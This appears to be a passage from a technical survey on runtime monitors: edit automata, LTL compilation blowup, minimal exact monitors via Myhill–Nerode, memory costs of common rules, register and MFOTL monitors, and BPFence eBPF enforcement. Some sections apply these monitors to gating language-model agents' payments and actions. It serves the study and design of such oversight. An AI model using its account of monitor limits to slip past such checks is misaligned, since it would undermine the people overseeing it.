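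An edit automaton gets its extra power from being able to delay actions. For example, to enforce the rule "every payment is eventually followed by a confirmation", it can suppress and store each payment while the program continues as if the payment had gone through. Once the program issues a confirmation, the automaton outputs the stored payments, followed by the confirmation. If no confirmation comes, it outputs no payments, and the output still satisfies the rule. Database transactions are similar in that their changes become visible only when the transaction is complete.

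Ligatti and colleagues prove that this method works for every *renewal property* that allows the empty trace and has a decidable test for finite histories. In a renewal property, an infinite trace is valid exactly when infinitely many of its prefixes are valid, so on a valid trace the automaton repeatedly reaches points where it can release what it has stored. All safety properties and some liveness properties are renewal properties.

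The rule "every resource that the program opens must eventually be closed" is a liveness property but not a renewal property. A program can keep opening a new resource before it closes the previous one. Each resource is eventually closed, so the infinite trace is valid, but after the first action at least one resource is always open. An edit automaton that waits until all resources are closed would wait forever.

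Delay is possible only if the program can continue without the real effect of its action. In an example from Ligatti and colleagues, a program sends an email and needs the reply, so the monitor cannot pretend to send the email and wait for the reply before deciding whether to send it. Ray uses the payment rule to prove that a gate in front of irreversible actions is strictly weaker than an edit automaton. The gate must either allow the payment, which it cannot take back if no confirmation follows, or block it and interfere with a program that would have confirmed it. Exact enforcement is therefore usually limited to safety properties for agents that send messages and move money.

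### Ten rules at once

Suppose there are ten secret files, each with one recipient who must not learn its contents. Rule i forbids a message to recipient i after the program has read file i. Not counting violation states, an automaton for one rule needs two states. A single automaton for all ten rules needs 2¹⁰ = 1,024 states, because it has to record which of the ten files the program has read.

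An exhaustive search may have to visit every combination of the automata's states for each state of the system. For example, a program with a single state that can read any of the files but never sends anything plainly obeys all ten rules, but a search of the combined product must visit 1,024 states to confirm this.

A live monitor is in only one of the 1,024 states at a time, so ten bits are enough to store its state. Nobody has to write out the combined automaton because, as Schneider notes, monitors that run side by side enforce the conjunction of their rules. Ten small monitors can each keep one bit and check each event against their own tables. If they block individual events instead of halting the program, all ten should finish checking an event before any of them updates its state. Otherwise one monitor might record an event that another has blocked.

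The search can often avoid the multiplication as well. A program satisfies all ten rules exactly when it satisfies each one, so an engineer can check each rule in a separate search. For the program that only reads files, each of the ten searches visits two product states, for a total of 20 visits instead of 1,024.

Searching each automaton separately does not show the joint effect of several rules. Suppose an engineer adds the rule "the event after a FileRead must be a Send" to the file rule. After a FileRead, every possible event breaks one of the two rules, so the program can only stop. Neither monitor detects a violation at that point, because each rule alone still permits some next event. To find such dead ends in advance, a search must track the states of both automata together.

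### Automata compiled from temporal logic

The automaton for the file rule is simple enough to draw by hand. For longer rules, engineers often write a formula in *linear temporal logic* (LTL) and use a tool to construct the automaton. LTL adds operators such as G ("always from now on"), F ("at some point from now on") and X ("at the next step") to ordinary logic. The file rule becomes G(FileRead → G ¬Send), which means that whenever the program reads a file, it never sends from then on.

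This formula leads to the three-state automaton above, but other short formulas lead to enormous ones. The growth can happen twice.

The usual construction begins with a nondeterministic *Büchi automaton*, a finite automaton that reads infinite traces. Each state records which parts of the formula the rest of the trace must satisfy. A formula of length n has up to about n parts, so there are up to about 2ⁿ sets of parts. The automaton is nondeterministic because a formula such as "a or b" can be true in more than one way, and the automaton can branch to a different state for each.

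A prefix is bad only if every possible guess leads to failure, so the checker has to track all the states the guesses could have reached instead of following a single guess. Each state of the new automaton is therefore a set of states of the old one, which raises the maximum number of states from about 2ⁿ to about 2^(2ⁿ).

Kupferman and Vardi prove that this double growth is sometimes unavoidable, even when the automaton for bad prefixes is allowed to be nondeterministic. In a slightly simplified version of their example, a program outputs words of k bits, then a marker, and then one more word, which must be new. When the marker arrives, the checker must have a record of which words have already appeared. There are 2ᵏ possible words and 2^(2ᵏ) possible sets of words. For k = 3, this gives 8 words and 256 sets, and for k = 5, 32 words and about 4.3 billion sets.

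The formula describes a violation by comparing the word after the marker, bit by bit, with a word at some earlier position. It doesn't have to list the words, so its length grows only with k². A newer paper, *Characterizing LTL Formulas by Examples (full version)* (2026), gives formulas whose length grows in proportion to n, rather than quadratically, and whose deterministic automata still need at least 2^(2ⁿ) states.

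Better compilers cannot remove this worst case. Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart, in *Runtime verification for LTL and TLTL*, construct the smallest possible deterministic monitor for each formula, and *A Note on Runtime Verification of Concurrent Systems* (2025) still gives that monitor's size as doubly exponential.

As with the ten rules, a live monitor needs less memory than the number of states suggests. A monitor for the rule about new words can store one bit for each possible word. For k = 5, it needs 32 bits, while a table of the whole automaton would have billions of rows. The monitor's memory still grows exponentially in k, but not doubly exponentially as the table does.

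Kupferman and Vardi also show how to avoid the second exponential in an exhaustive search. The automaton only needs to accept at least one bad prefix of each trace that breaks the rule, rather than every bad prefix. For the kinds of safety formula they expect people to write in practice, such an automaton is no harder to construct than the original Büchi automaton.

With this shortcut, the automaton may detect a violation late. In the formula G(p ∨ (Xq ∧ X¬q)), for example, Xq ∧ X¬q requires q to be both true and false at the next step, which is impossible, so the whole formula is equivalent to Gp. A history is therefore bad as soon as p fails, but an automaton built from the formula as written detects the contradiction only one step later. This delay is harmless in a search, which still finds the violation, but it is too long for a monitor that has to block an irreversible action. Formulas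 without such hidden contradictions, including Gp itself, do not cause the delay.

A live monitor can also work without building the automaton in advance. After each event, it can rewrite the formula into the condition that the rest of the trace must satisfy, a method called *progression*. For the file rule, the formula stays the same until the first FileRead, when it becomes G ¬Send. A later Send turns it into "false". These three formulas correspond to q₀, q₁ and q_F, but the monitor computes each one only when the run reaches it. To detect every violation as early as possible, the monitor must also test at each step whether any continuation could still satisfy the remaining formula.

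Winkler, Klassen and colleagues (2026) compared the two methods in *Progression- vs Automata-based Anticipatory Monitoring of LTL over Finite Traces (Extended Version)*, using several collections of formulas and traces, including real event logs from business processes. Progression handled 18% more of the benchmarks than automata constructed in advance, because automaton construction timed out on large formulas. Running both methods in parallel handled about 30% more. Where both methods succeeded, the automaton was about twice as fast.

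Winkler and colleagues note that the large formulas in business process monitoring are typically conjunctions of many constraints. If the constraints are separate safety rules, and nobody needs early warning of conflicts between them, using a small automaton for each rule avoids the computationally intensive construction of a single automaton for the whole conjunction.

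## How much an exact checker must remember

The monitor for the file rule uses one bit, while the monitor for the rule about new words stores one bit for every possible word. Other designs might use less memory, but every safety property has a smallest exact monitor, and we can calculate its size from the rule alone.

### Equivalent histories

Let Bad again be the set of bad prefixes of a safety property. Two histories h and h′ are *equivalent*, written h ≡ h′, if every possible continuation leaves them with the same verdict:

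h ≡ h′ if and only if, for every τ ∈ Σ*, hτ ∈ Bad ⇔ h′τ ∈ Bad

The empty continuation counts too, so a bad prefix is never equivalent to a history that is not bad.

Under the file rule, "Compute" and "Send, Send, Compute" are equivalent. Neither contains a FileRead, so any continuation that breaks the rule after one also breaks it after the other. "Compute" and "FileRead" are not equivalent, because the continuation "Send" breaks the rule only after "FileRead". One such continuation is enough to show that two histories are not equivalent, but a proof of equivalence has to cover all continuations.

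The relation divides histories into classes. All bad prefixes fall into one class, since every continuation of a bad prefix still breaks the rule. For the file rule, the other histories form two classes: those without a FileRead, and those with a FileRead but no later Send.

Two equivalent histories remain equivalent when the same event is added to both. If h ≡ h′, then he ≡ h′e for every event e, because a continuation τ of he is the continuation eτ of h. *An introduction to finite automata and their connection to logic* (2010) calls an equivalence relation with this property a *right congruence*. The current class and the next event therefore determine the next class, which is the update condition that every usable summary must meet.

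### The smallest exact monitor

A deterministic monitor whose verdict depends only on its current state is *exact* if, after every history, it reports a violation precisely when that history is a bad prefix. The following result applies the Myhill–Nerode theorem, a classical theorem about finite automata, to monitors.

*The smallest exact monitor for a safety property has one state for each class of equivalent histories. A finite exact monitor exists if and only if there are finitely many classes.*

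This monitor's states are the classes. It starts in the class of the empty history, and an event e takes it from the class of h to the class of he. The class of bad prefixes is the only state that reports a violation. After any history h, the monitor is in the class of h, so its verdict is correct.

No exact monitor can have fewer states. Suppose that h and h′ lead an exact monitor to the same state. Any continuation τ then takes it from there to one and the same later state, so it gives the same verdict on hτ and h′τ. Both verdicts are correct, so h ≡ h′. Histories from different classes must therefore lead to different states, and the monitor has at least one state per class. ∎

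If a rule already has a finite automaton, an algorithm can find the classes. Parker (2011), in *Automata-based properties*, notes that the minimal deterministic automaton is unique apart from the names of its states, and that partition refinement finds it efficiently. The algorithm starts with two groups of states, accepting and non-accepting. It splits a group whenever some event takes two of its members to different groups, and stops when no group needs splitting.

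A check that stops the first violation doesn't need a state for histories that already contain a violation. It still needs a separate state for each remaining class, because if two histories lead it to the same state, it blocks the same continuations after both. If there are N of these classes, the check must store at least log₂ N bits, rounded up.

The lower bound applies only to exact monitors. Diekert, Muscholl and Walukiewicz (2015), in *A Note on Monitors and Büchi automata*, use a weaker definition, under which every alarm must be correct but some violations may go undetected. In one of their examples, a run must begin with exactly n events a followed by a b, and never contain two b's in a row. This rule has n + 4 classes, including the class of violations, so for n = 100 an exact monitor needs 104 states. A monitor that checks only for two b's in a row needs three, but it raises no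 alarm when a run begins with 101 a's, which already breaks the rule. Diekert and colleagues remark that the smallest monitor in this weaker sense is rarely the best. In the extreme case, it raises an alarm only on a symbol that never occurs.

Grouping equivalent histories also saves work outside monitoring. *Stateful CARS* (2026), a sampling method for language-model agents that must obey a policy, groups histories by a key that can include the state of a policy automaton, relevant database facts, permissions and the remaining budget. If a continuation is invalid after every reachable history with a given key, the sampler can rule it out for all of them, including those it has never visited. The key must reflect the results of the agent's tool calls, because two histories with the same actions but different results may allow different continuations. A key that separates more histories than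 the policy requires reduces reuse but causes no errors.

### What happens when the memory is too small

If a deterministic monitor is in the same state after two histories that are not equivalent, it must make a mistake on some continuation of one of them.

The proof takes a continuation τ that separates the two histories. Say that hτ is a bad prefix and h′τ is not. The monitor goes through the same states while it reads τ in both cases. If it raises an alarm along the way, the alarm is false for h′τ. If it raises none, it misses the violation in hτ. ∎

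This argument holds whether the monitor state is a bit pattern or a written summary of a transcript, as long as the verdict depends only on the state and later events.

Suppose a monitor enforces the rule "never more refunds than sales" by storing the surplus of sales over refunds, but it cannot count beyond 3. It stores 3 after either three or four sales. If four refunds follow, blocking the fourth wrongly stops a permitted refund in the run with four sales, while allowing it misses the violation in the run with three. *Quantitative and Approximate Monitoring* (2021) treats such cases as a trade-off between precision and resources, in which a fixed number of states can represent a counter up to some magnitude and larger values are underestimated. If the monitor acts on this underestimate, it errs only by blocking permitted refunds.

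Designers can choose which kind of error a monitor with a small memory makes. The monitor can allow an event if at least one permitted history with the current summary may be followed by that event. Fong proves that such a monitor accepts every permitted history and perhaps some forbidden ones, so it can miss violations but never raises a false alarm. Alternatively, the monitor can allow an event only if every permitted history with that summary may be followed by it. This design never misses a violation but can raise false alarms. It is usually safer for irreversible actions, though it overblocks in the same way as "never send".

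If two inequivalent histories leave a randomized monitor with the same probability of being in each state, then, as in the earlier result for memoryless checks, the chance of a false alarm and the chance of a miss on a separating continuation add up to 1. But even a monitor with few states can have different state probabilities after different histories, and those probabilities carry some information about the past.

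Chadha, Sistla and Viswanathan's *On the Expressiveness and Complexity of Randomization in Finite State Monitors* studies finite monitors that can toss coins when they change state. If such a monitor must never raise a false alarm but may sometimes miss a violation, it can monitor exactly the regular safety properties. If both errors are allowed, and the monitor only has to reject forbidden runs with a probability above some threshold x and permitted runs with a probability of at most x, it can monitor some safety properties that are not regular. If it must also keep a fixed margin ε from the threshold, rejecting every run with a probability either above x + ε or below x − ε, it can again monitor only the regular safety properties. With such a margin, coin tosses therefore do not help a finite monitor enforce a rule that has infinitely many classes.

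### The memory cost of some common rules

The following table counts the classes before any violation, which is the number of states a check needs to stop the first violation.

| Rule | Classes before any violation | Memory | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| No Send after FileRead | 2 | 1 bit | |
| At most two failures | 3 | 2 bits | |
| Deploy only after k sign-offs in a fixed order | k + 1 | log₂(k + 1) bits, rounded up | k = 10: 11 classes, 4 bits |
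| Deploy only after k sign-offs in any order | 2ᵏ | k bits | k = 10: 1,024 classes, 10 bits |
| No b exactly n steps after an a | 2ⁿ | n bits | n = 20: 1,048,576 classes, 20 bits |
| Never more refunds than sales | infinitely many | no fixed amount | |

The failure rule is an example from Parker. Its three classes correspond to zero, one and two failures so far.

Suppose that k named people must each sign off before a program may deploy. If they must sign in a fixed order, and a signature out of turn does not count, the check needs to record only the number of valid signatures so far, from 0 to k. If they may sign in any order, it must record who has signed. Given two different sets of signatories, some person, say Ana, belongs to one set but not the other. Call the set that includes her the first. If everyone except Ana then signs and the program deploys, the deployment is permitted if the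 first set had already signed, but forbidden if the second had. Each of the 2ᵏ sets therefore has its own class.

A small change to such a rule can greatly change how much the checker must remember. "Deploy only after any two of ten people have signed" has just 12 classes: one for no signatures, ten for exactly one signature (one class per possible signer), and one for signatures from two or more people, when the checker no longer has to remember who signed.

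The system can also reduce the number of states the checker needs, without any change to the rule. If the approval software lets each person sign only after the previous one, signatures never arrive in another order, and k + 1 states are enough even though the rule allows any order. Fong makes a similar point about events that can happen only once. Such a restriction sometimes comes from the environment rather than the policy.

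The rule about a and b takes more memory to check than its wording suggests. Whether a b is allowed now depends on whether the event n steps ago was an a. Whether a b is allowed at the next step depends on the event n − 1 steps ago, and so on. The checker must therefore record which of the last n events were a's, which gives 2ⁿ patterns. Each pattern can occur without a violation, in a sequence of a's and a neutral event c.

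No two patterns can share a state. Suppose two patterns differ at some event, and each is followed by w neutral events and then a b, with w chosen so that the b comes exactly n steps after that event. The b breaks the rule for the pattern with an a there but not for the other.

A nondeterministic automaton for the bad prefixes of this rule needs only n + 2 states, or 22 for n = 20: a starting state, a chain of n states, and an accepting state. It stays in the starting state until it guesses that the current a will cause a violation. It then counts steps along the chain and accepts if a b arrives at the right moment. A live monitor has to track every guess that is still possible. For n = 20, there are about a million combinations of guesses, and the monitor can store the current one in 20 bits, one for each position in the chain.

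The notation engineers use to write a monitor can also make its text much longer. *Determinizing Monitors for HML with Recursion* (2016) studies monitors written as expressions in a small formal language and measures the size of those expressions. For one family of languages, a nondeterministic automaton needs n + 1 states and a deterministic one needs 2ⁿ. Any monitor expression for the same language has size at least on the order of 2ⁿ, and a deterministic expression has size doubly exponential in n. These figures measure the monitor's text, not the memory it needs while it runs.

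Heng (2026), in *Global Coherence*, applies the Myhill–Nerode theorem to the software that surrounds a team of language-model agents and decides which of their actions take effect. In the example, the agents have a budget of B units and k obligations, which they may fulfil in any order before they finish. After finishing, they may do nothing more. Heng proves that the smallest deterministic monitor has exactly (B + 1)2ᵏ + 2 states: one for each combination of remaining budget and fulfilled obligations, one for a successful finish and one for a violation. With a budget of 20 command runs and three obligations, the monitor has 170 states. The software can store the remaining budget in 5 bits and the obligations in 3, plus a little more to record whether the run has ended.

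For refunds and sales, each possible surplus is its own class. If one history has a surplus of 2 and another a surplus of 5, three more refunds would break the rule after the first but not after the second. Surpluses have no upper limit, so by the theorem no finite monitor is exact. Madhukar gives the same kind of example, in which one event must always have occurred more often than another. The required memory still grows slowly. After t events the surplus is at most t, so about log₂ t bits are enough, or 20 bits after a million events. A similar question of how large the stored values can become arises for rules that compare amounts or measure time.

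### Monitors classified by what they keep

A monitor's memory can be measured by the kind of information it keeps as well as by its number of states. Fong orders policy classes by the kind of information. An *abstraction* α maps each history h to a summary α(h) that satisfies the update condition. A policy belongs to the class of α if a monitor that stores only α(h) can enforce it exactly. This holds if and only if any two permitted histories with the same summary are equivalent under the policy.

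The summaries form a *lattice* when ordered by which histories they separate, meaning that any two have a least upper bound and a greatest lower bound. The upper bound stores both summaries, while the lower bound separates two histories only if both summaries do.

Fong studies one kind of summary, the *shallow history*, which is the set of events that have occurred, without their order or number. A monitor that keeps only this set is a *shallow history automaton*. It can enforce the file rule by checking whether the set contains FileRead, and it can also enforce the rule about sign-offs in any order.

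Several established security policies need no more than this. The best known is the Chinese Wall policy, which prevents conflicts of interest among consultants. A consultant who has seen one bank's records may keep reading them and may also read an oil company's, but may not open those of a competing bank. The decision depends on which records the consultant has already seen, but not on the order in which they were seen.

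Even the set of past events can contain far more information than a policy needs. Suppose there are three industries with four companies each, and every company has 100 records. A monitor that keeps one bit for each record stores 1,200 bits per consultant. But the policy depends only on which company, if any, the consultant has chosen in each industry. There are 5³ = 125 classes to distinguish, which takes 7 bits.

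The *low-water-mark* policy protects trustworthy data from less trustworthy sources. When a program reads data of lower integrity than its own, its integrity level falls to match, and it may no longer write to anything above that level. The lowest level read so far depends only on the set of past reads, not on their order.

*One-out-of-k authorization* sorts programs into types such as browsers, editors and shells according to what they do. Each type has a set of permitted actions, and at least one of these sets must contain everything a program does. A program that has opened a network connection counts as a browser and can no longer read the user's files. The monitor could store even less than the set of past actions, because it only has to track which types are still possible. With three types, it would have to distinguish at most seven non-empty combinations.

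*Assured pipelines* require steps to happen in a particular order. For example, a document might have to be created, then checked, then released. A checker can enforce this order by remembering only the set of past steps, as long as each step happens at most once and the steps never form a loop. If the set contains creation and checking, creation must have come first. But if a document can return from checking to editing and back again, the set no longer shows which step came last. Fong handles this case with a *forgetful* shallow history automaton, which erases the earlier steps on a document whenever it records a new one.

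Shallow history automata cannot enforce some other rules exactly. Fong proves this with a policy that allows only the sequences abcd and badc and their beginnings. The next event must be c after "ab" and d after "ba". A shallow history automaton stores the same set, {a, b}, after both, so if it allows both permitted sequences, it must allow c and d after either beginning. It then also accepts abdc and bacd, which the policy forbids.

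The shallow history fails even though it can use more bits than an exact monitor needs. Four events have 16 possible subsets, so it takes up to 4 bits. An exact monitor needs only 3, because the policy has eight classes before a violation: one for the empty history, three each along the two sequences, and one that the complete sequences share. "At most two failures" is a simpler example. Two bits are enough to enforce it, but a set of past events is the same after one failure as after two, so no set can enforce the rule, whatever its size, unless its elements contain more than the bare event.

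The comparison depends on the choice of events. If each event includes its position in the run, such as "a at step 1" and "b at step 2", the order can be recovered from the set of events, so a shallow history holds as much information as the full record. Fong concludes that a fair comparison of monitors requires a fixed set of events.

Forgetting events can let a shallow history automaton enforce more policies, but not every safety property. Fong constructs a policy in which each of the eight three-letter sequences of a and b may be followed by a different maximum number of further a's, so an exact monitor must distinguish all eight. Whatever its rule for forgetting, the automaton can store only one of the four subsets of {a, b}, so at least two sequences share a state. It then allows as many further a's after the sequence with the lower limit as after the one with the higher limit.

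Stack inspection cannot enforce the file rule, which a shallow history can, but it can enforce "do not call b while a is running". A shallow history cannot enforce that rule because it records only the set of past events. After a program has called a and returned from it, the set contains the call and the return. If the program calls a again, the set stays the same, even though calling b is now forbidden.

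### Keeping only part of the sequence

Another way to limit memory is to keep events in order but cap how many the monitor can store. Talhi, Tawbi and Debbabi (2008), in *Execution Monitoring Enforcement under Memory-Limitation Constraints*, model such monitors as *bounded history automata*, whose states are histories of limited length. They classify policies by whether a monitor with that limit can enforce them, and connect these automata with *locally testable* properties. A property is locally testable if, for some fixed k, one can decide whether a sequence satisfies it from its first and last k − 1 events and the set of blocks of k consecutive events that occur in it.

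The simplest locally testable rules forbid certain blocks of consecutive events. For example, "No Send immediately after FileRead" forbids one block of length two. To enforce a ban on blocks of length k, a monitor can keep the latest k − 1 events and check whether the next event would complete a forbidden block. "No b exactly n steps after an a" also forbids blocks, here of length n + 1, so keeping the latest n events is enough. This rule still takes a lot of memory when n is large, because the monitor must remember which of those n events were a's.

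The original file rule is not locally testable for any k. In one run, the program sends a message and much later reads a file. In a second run, it reads the file first and sends the message much later. If both runs have k or more Compute steps before, between and after the two events, they have the same beginning, the same end and the same blocks of length k, but only the second breaks the rule. A monitor that keeps only the latest thousand events fails for the same reason, because it no longer has a record of the FileRead after a thousand Compute steps.

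A bounded monitor that can choose what to keep avoids this difficulty by storing only the first FileRead. The memory an exact check needs depends on how many distinctions the rule makes among past sequences of events. The length of the run matters only if longer runs keep adding distinctions, as they do for refunds and sales. With three kinds of event, a complete record of a million steps takes about 1.6 million bits, but checking the file rule requires only one bit.

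## Policies that compare values, count events or set deadlines

No finite automaton can enforce the rule "pay only a payee that an earlier lookup returned" if there is no limit on the possible account numbers, because it would need infinitely many states to record which accounts lookups have returned. The rule's author does not know in advance which accounts those will be. If only ten accounts were possible, ten one-bit monitors would be enough, as for the ten secret files.

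Other practical rules depend on times as well as values. Kekatos and colleagues wrote policies for agents, including one that requires consent given in the past 24 hours and another that concerns three actuations of a device within six hours.

### A monitor with stored values

A monitor for such rules has a state (q, V). The control state q is one of finitely many, as in an automaton, and V holds stored values, such as numbers, sets or tables. Each transition can test V, change it and move to a new control state.

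*A Theory of Register Monitors* (Ferrère, Henzinger and Saraç, 2018) studies the case where V consists of a fixed number of integers, called *registers*, and the monitor performs a limited number of operations per event. In one example, a server receives requests and issues grants, and while it is active every grant must match an earlier request. The control state records whether the server is active, and a register x counts the waiting requests. A request adds 1 to x. A grant subtracts 1, and the rule permits it only if x > 0. Switching the server off resets x to 0.

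For the payee rule, V is the set of accounts that lookups have returned. The control state is q₀ while the rule is intact and q_F after a violation. A lookup adds its results to V as soon as it returns. Before a payment to p takes effect, the monitor tests whether p ∈ V. Here is a run with five events:

| Event | Test | State afterwards | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| (start) | | (q₀, ∅) | |
| Lookup returns A17 | | (q₀, {A17}) | allow |
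| Read an email that mentions C88 | | (q₀, {A17}) | allow |
| Pay A17 | A17 ∈ V: true | (q₀, {A17}) | allow |
| Lookup returns B52 | | (q₀, {A17, B52}) | allow |
| Pay C88 | C88 ∈ V: false | (q_F, {A17, B52}) | block |

The control state takes up a single bit here. Almost all the memory goes into V.

### How the memory grows

Like the monitor for sign-offs in any order, an exact monitor for the payee rule has to keep a whole set, here V. If two histories lead to different sets, some account belongs to only one of them, and the rule allows a payment to that account after one history but not after the other.

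A table with one bit per possible account takes m bits for m possible accounts. If account numbers are 64 bits long, that is 2 to the power of 64 bits, which is far too large, so the monitor keeps a list instead. A list of 1,000 accounts takes 64,000 bits. A more compact encoding would save little, because there are about 2 to the power of 55,500 different sets of 1,000 such numbers, and telling them apart takes about 55,500 bits.

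A single register can encode a whole list as one arbitrarily large integer, but the integer still grows with the list, and extracting anything from it takes time. Ferrère and colleagues prove that six registers are enough to monitor every computable safety property if the monitor can add register values together and may raise the alarm late. The monitor stores incoming events in the registers and uses them to simulate a computer that processes the events, possibly with a delay.

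This does not help a monitor that has to stop the violation itself. In this model, numbers arrive digit by digit, and the monitor can perform only a fixed number of operations for each digit. Even if it can also multiply registers, it cannot always detect at once that a number has occurred earlier in the sequence. It would need to do so to enforce, for example, a rule that every key in a security protocol must be new.

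Counting up to a fixed limit needs much less memory. A rule of "at most N payments" takes log₂(N + 1) bits, rounded up, or 7 bits for N = 100, just as sign-offs in a fixed order do. A budget of $10,000, counted in cents, has 1,000,001 possible totals and takes 20 bits. If the limit applies to each payee separately, the monitor needs a count for every payee who has received money, so its memory again grows with the number of accounts.

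Checking a rule about an average also takes little memory. Ferrère and colleagues give the rule that the average number of waiting requests over time must never exceed 5. Their monitor stores the number of waiting requests x, the elapsed time t and the sum r of all values of x so far, and checks that r ≤ 5t. As long as the rule holds, r is at most about 5t, so after a million steps it still fits in 23 bits.

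Some rules need several counters. Ferrère and colleagues consider k + 1 kinds of event, where each kind must always have occurred at least as often as the kind before it. They prove that a monitor that can only increase, copy and compare counters can enforce this rule with k + 1 counters but not with k. In the proof, the number of classes of equivalent histories with up to n events grows at least in proportion to nᵏ. With k counters, the number of reachable configurations that behave differently grows only in proportion to nᵏ⁻¹, because adding the same amount to every counter changes no comparison. Extra control states multiply this smaller number by a constant, so for large enough n there are still fewer configurations than classes.

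The number of timestamps that must be stored for a time window depends on the policy. "Pay only if the user has consented within the last 24 hours" requires only the time of the latest consent, because that consent expires last. "At most three payments in any 24 hours" requires the times of the last three payments. The oldest determines when the next payment may go out, and the other two determine when later payments may follow. A limit of N events per window therefore requires N timestamps.

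In the worst case, the monitor must store every relevant timestamp in the window. Suppose a payment may go out only if a request arrived exactly 24 hours earlier, to the second. The monitor must then record which of the last 86,400 seconds had a request. This is the timed version of the rule "no b exactly n steps after an a".

A less exact rule needs less memory. If payments may go out between 24 and 25 hours after a request, the permitted periods for requests less than an hour apart overlap. The monitor can merge these periods and store only the start and end of each merged period, of which there are at most 25 at any time. Similarly, the monitors in *Multi-Property Temporal Logic Monitoring* (2026) store a variable-sized set of time intervals for each operator with a time bound. Without data values, an operator with no time bound needs only constant storage.

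*On the Expressiveness and Monitoring of Metric Temporal Logic* (2018) describes a more direct method, which records every event in the window in an array that slides along the trace. Each column holds one event's timestamp and the truth value of each part of the formula at that event. If at most k events occur per unit of time, a window of r units needs about k · r columns. At ten events per second, a 24-hour window needs about 864,000.

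### When a monitor can discard a value

A monitor can discard a stored value once that value can no longer affect the verdict on any possible continuation. The payee rule as written never allows this, because an account that a lookup returned on the first day is still a permitted payee a year later.

Small changes to the rule let the monitor discard entries. If a lookup permits payments for only 24 hours, the monitor can store the time of the latest lookup for each account and delete the entry a day later. Its memory then depends on how many accounts the program looks up in a day, not on how long the program has been running. If each lookup permits a single payment, the monitor removes the account from V after the payment. If only the latest lookup counts, each new result replaces the contents of V.

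Ferrère and colleagues give an example of replacement in which an inactive server broadcasts a key. Every request and grant in the next active period must carry this key. The monitor stores only the current key, because later verdicts don't depend on earlier keys.

All of these changes make the rule stricter, so they can block legitimate payments. For example, a 24-hour expiry blocks a payment to a supplier whose details the program looked up two days ago, unless the program repeats the lookup.

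### First-order temporal logic with time bounds

Linear temporal logic can express "whenever the program pays, it has looked something up before", but it has no variables for requiring that both events concern the same account. *Metric first-order temporal logic* (MFOTL) adds such variables, the quantifiers "for all" and "there exists", and time bounds on the temporal operators. *From Complex Event Processing to Simple Event Processing* (2017) describes each event in MFOTL as a small database that a formula can query. For instance, withdraw(u, a) is true if the current event is a withdrawal of amount a by user u.

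Let O mean "at some point up to now". The payee rule is then:

G ∀p (Pay(p) → O Returned(p))

In words, whenever the program pays any p, some lookup has already returned p. Writing O with the interval [0, 24 h] limits the rule to lookups from the past day. MFOTL also supports sums, averages, minima and maxima over several events, so a formula can limit a user's total withdrawals.

The operator S, "since", can express permissions that someone may withdraw. Suppose that a payee must have come from a lookup and that nobody has revoked it since:

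G ∀p (Pay(p) → (¬Revoked(p) S Returned(p)))

To evaluate this formula, a monitor does not have to reread the trace. "φ S ψ" is true now if ψ is true now, or if φ is true now and "φ S ψ" was true one step ago. The monitor therefore keeps a table T of all accounts for which the "since" part is true, and updates it after each event:

T′ = (T minus the accounts just revoked) ∪ the accounts just returned

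If a lookup returns A17 and B52, the table becomes {A17, B52}. Revoking A17 leaves {B52}, so a later payment to A17 breaks the rule. If the rule has a time bound, the table also stores the time of each account's latest lookup, and the monitor deletes rows that are too old. The monitor keeps one table for each temporal operator in a formula and updates the tables for inner operators before those for the outer operators that depend on them.

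This method comes from database research. *Efficient checking of temporal integrity constraints using bounded history encoding* (Chomicki, 1995) added auxiliary tables to each state of a database so that the database could check rules about past states without storing those states. The tables contain only what those rules need. A published review of the work points out that they cannot answer general questions about the past, and that any encoding that preserves the full history takes arbitrarily more space. Anyone who may later want to investigate a run for other reasons still has to keep a log.

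Chomicki's rules refer only to the past. According to *From propositional to first-order monitoring* (2013), Basin and colleagues extended the method to operators that refer to a limited time into the future. MonPoly, a command-line tool that checks logs against MFOTL formulas, uses an incremental algorithm of this kind. Kekatos and colleagues used MonPoly on the agent logs, and *A Scalable Querying Scheme for Memory-efficient Runtime Models with History* (2020) describes it as the reference point in evaluations of other monitoring tools.

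Operators that refer to the future can delay the verdict. *Runtime Verification of Temporal Properties over Out-of-order Data Streams* (2017) gives the example "p holds throughout the next three time units". If p fails immediately, MonPoly doesn't report the violation until the first event more than three units later. The paper's prototype reports it at once and, unlike MonPoly, accepts events that arrive out of order. But MonPoly could express three of the paper's four test formulas, and on those it was faster than the prototype, by a factor of up to about 1,000. A gate that has to decide before each payment can avoid the delay by using rules about the past, such as the two formulas above.

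The tables are smaller than the trace, but they have no fixed size. For the payee rule, T is the set V, with one row for every account that a lookup has returned.

### BPFence: stateful rules inside the Linux kernel

A monitor inside an operating system's kernel cannot let its tables grow freely. Galletta (2026), in *Enforcement of In-Kernel Stateful Security Policies via eBPF*, presents BPFence, which compiles policies into programs for eBPF, a technology for running small programs inside the Linux kernel. These programs run whenever a process opens a file, connects to a network or performs another monitored operation. The kernel rejects any eBPF program with unbounded loops, and the programs cannot request more memory while they run. They keep their state in *maps*, tables whose capacity is fixed when the policy is loaded.

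Galletta's main example is an attacker who has broken into a server and wants to reach another machine. The attacker reads a private key for SSH, a protocol for remote login, then connects to port 22 on the other machine and executes a command. Many legitimate programs perform each of these steps. The policy therefore defines two *historical predicates*:

- `key_read` becomes true when the process reads an SSH key.
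- `ssh_connected` becomes true when the process connects to port 22 while `key_read` is true.

Once `ssh_connected` is true, the kernel kills the process if it tries to execute another program.

Each historical predicate needs one bit, which, once set to 1, stays at 1 until the process ends. Because `ssh_connected` depends on `key_read`, the two bits also record the order of the events, which a shallow history does not record.

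BPFence can also set deadlines, such as "a process must close each file within five seconds of opening it". When a process opens a file, the monitor creates an *instance* containing the deadline and the file's identifying number. If the process closes that file in time, the monitor deletes the instance. Otherwise, it raises an alert and deletes the instance when the deadline passes. It can only raise an alert, because there is no action to block when a process fails to do something. The eBPF programs run only when an event occurs, so a separate background program looks for expired deadlines.

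Galletta calculates how much memory a monitor needs. For a policy with a prohibitions, b deadline clauses and n historical predicates, the size in bits is at most:

a + 2b + n + M · Σⱼ (64 + vⱼ · w)

M is the maximum number of open instances per deadline clause. Each instance of clause j stores a 64-bit deadline and vⱼ values of w bits each. The SSH policy has one prohibition and two historical predicates, so it needs 3 bits. Adding the rule about closing files, with 64-bit values and M = 100, raises this to 1 + 2 + 2 + 100 · 128 = 12,805 bits, about 1.6 kilobytes. All but 5 of these bits are for open deadlines. The implementation uses more because each predicate takes a whole map entry, but the number of entries per process is still fixed.

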